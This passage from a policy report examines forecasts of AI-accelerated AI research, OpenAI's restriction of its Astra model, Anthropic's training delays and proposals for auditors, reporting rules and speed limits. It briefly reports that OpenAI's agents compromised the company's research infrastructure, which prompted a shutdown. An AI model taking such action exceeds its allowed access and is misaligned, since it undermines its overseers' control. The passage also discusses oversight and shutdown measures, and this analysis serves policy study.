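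The group got late 2027 by extrapolating the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI does, and mid-2028 by extrapolating employees' reports of their own productivity. Its main model gives a median of February 2027 when the group keeps only the runs that match the 1.7-fold figure, and a later date when it also requires a smaller effect of 1.2-fold in May.

The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them depend on data from one company. METR's estimate is also very uncertain. The forecast moved this far because of one report, so it could move back if the next report is less dramatic.

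In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi predicts somewhat slower progress. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as expected rather than possible.

OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision by March 2028, which is later and less ambitious than what the AI Futures Project forecasts. In its November update, OpenAI estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March. They succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for running models. Full automation requires AI to do even the tasks it is worst at, so it could still be a long way off, even though the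 average success rate doubled in seven months.

### Restricting one model at OpenAI

Governments already restrict the sale of AI chips, but a limit on chips doesn't stop software from improving. At Tadepalli's pooled rate, effective compute would still grow 2.5-fold a year on a fixed stock of chips, at least until a lack of experiments slowed the research.

Restricting a single model has a similar weakness, as OpenAI found in the summer of 2026. On July 20, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service it used for training and brought it back with restrictions. Reinforcement learning on its newest models stopped for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cites preliminary evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at cyberattacks. On August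 7, OpenAI moved Astra into more secure computing environments. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading company slowing a model specifically because of such concerns.

In the following week, the number of chips allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These percentages imply that, out of every 100 chips, Astra-class models went from using about 25 to 10 and other models from about 75 to 88, leaving about 2 no longer in use.

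The restriction therefore moved most of the compute to other work instead of leaving it idle. It may still have slowed research, because the other models were probably less capable than Astra and the chips may have gone to less valuable projects. OpenAI was trying to contain a risky model, not to slow its research as a whole. But a government that wanted to slow the software loop could not rely on restricting a company's best model while leaving the rest of its research alone.

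One way to close this gap is to limit the compute a company may use for AI research of any kind. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, prefers such caps to rules that block a model when it reaches a certain level of ability. A cap would limit experiments and the number of AI systems doing research. It would not stop those systems from finding ways to do more with the remaining compute, so its effect, like the rest of the debate, depends on the unsettled question of how well thinking can replace experiments.

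### Anthropic's delays

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if safety work has not progressed enough by January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* reports that the company is also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

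As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project modelled all three delays. Lifland reports that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because the rest of the research continues during the delay. When the run starts in January, the researchers can use whatever they have discovered since November, so the model should be better than the one they would have trained six weeks earlier.

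| Delay | Superhuman AI researcher arrives later by | AI for nearly all white-collar work arrives later by |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait for every new model | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months |

A waiting period slows progress more than a one-time delay of the same length because it applies to every round of the loop. As the loop speeds up, the wait also lengthens each round by a larger percentage. If a new generation of AI takes three months to build, a 14-day wait makes each round about 15% longer. If a generation takes one month, the same wait makes each round almost 50% longer. If each model has to wait 90 days before it can help build the next, there can be at most about four generations a year, however quickly the AI researchers work.

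The rule works only if it covers small improvements. Lifland's estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that, from January 2027, the wait applies to every incremental change in a model. Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might release many slightly better models without waiting. Companies could also keep improving the tools and low-level code around a model they were already allowed to use.

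Outsiders can't easily check voluntary delays. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see when the run begins. Safety research is exempt from the 14-day wait, and Anthropic decides what counts as safety research. The delay was also not entirely new, since Anthropic had told investors in October that it had postponed a pretraining run for more than a month. Tech Trenches accepts that the company did postpone something, because a false statement to investors carries legal risk.

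### How would anyone know it had begun?

Faster progress alone would not show that an explosion has started, because it could be a one-off speed-up. Each successive doubling of software efficiency would have to take less time than the last. Researchers would also need to rule out more chips or more staff as the cause, and check that AI could sustain the acceleration after people had finished handing work over to it.

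If the AI Futures Project's figures of 1.2-fold in May and 1.7-fold in November are both right, AI's contribution grew over those six months. That growth is consistent with the start of an explosion, but also with ordinary adoption, because researchers were giving AI more of their work throughout the period.

Companies can watch for signs that appear before progress speeds up. OpenAI tracks how often agents finish research tasks without help and how much its researchers spend on them. At public prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, 62% more than in September. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's compute and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. These answers are subjective, but the questions require researchers to compare AI with something they value.

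Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a twofold speed-up, which can be either observed or expected. On November 10, five days after METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in an amended filing to investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The announcement is therefore a forecast by the people with the best data, and it doesn't establish that AI had already doubled the pace or that progress had become self-sustaining.

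### Reporting, auditors and a speed limit

Chan and colleagues want governments to be able to see an intelligence explosion coming. They propose placing auditors inside frontier AI companies and requiring the companies to report how much of their research AI does, how fast their AI is improving, how they divide their research spending and whether AI makes high-stakes research decisions. They also want governments to develop ways to control an explosion, including:

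- a speed limit on the growth of AI capabilities
- safety requirements that a company must meet before it continues development
- monitoring of risky experiments, with a way to shut them down
- secure research environments, such as networks with no connection to the internet
- international agreements to slow down, and tools to verify them

Reporting has the most support. OpenAI agrees that the law should require companies to publish signs that AI is speeding up AI research, and it already publishes some voluntarily. But the companies that most need watching may cooperate less. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi doubts that anyone could write a reporting rule that a determined company would find hard to game.

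Auditors could check the reports, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have promised outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. According to thezvi, neither has fully kept the promise, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. The same concern led to the redactions in METR's report. A government auditor could see more than the public does, but each additional person who knows how a company trains its models increases the risk that a rival will find out.

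An auditor also needs some power to act. Karpf's objection in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) was to Amodei's plan, which compared outside evaluators to bank regulators, but it applies here too. Bank regulators are effective because the government can punish a bank that ignores them. Chan and colleagues' safety requirements and shutdown powers would partly meet this objection if governments made them binding.

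A speed limit would need an agreed way to measure speed. METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on which reasonable method it used. A company near the limit would argue for whichever method gave the lowest number, and could concentrate on abilities that the official tests missed. The waiting period is cruder but easier to enforce, because an inspector only has to check when a company finished a model and when it began using the model for research.

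The hardest objection to slowing down is that a country that does so may lose its lead. Amodei thinks the United States has room to slow down somewhat. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes his argument that delaying critical levels of AI ability by a year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so it would probably need an international agreement.

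Governments showed little interest in a slowdown that autumn. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's call for one, and that China's leader Xi Jinping described it as a "Cold War playbook". A software slowdown would also be harder to verify than a limit on chips. Inspectors can count the chips in a data centre, but they can't tell from the outside whether those chips are being used to answer customers' questions or to search for a better training algorithm.
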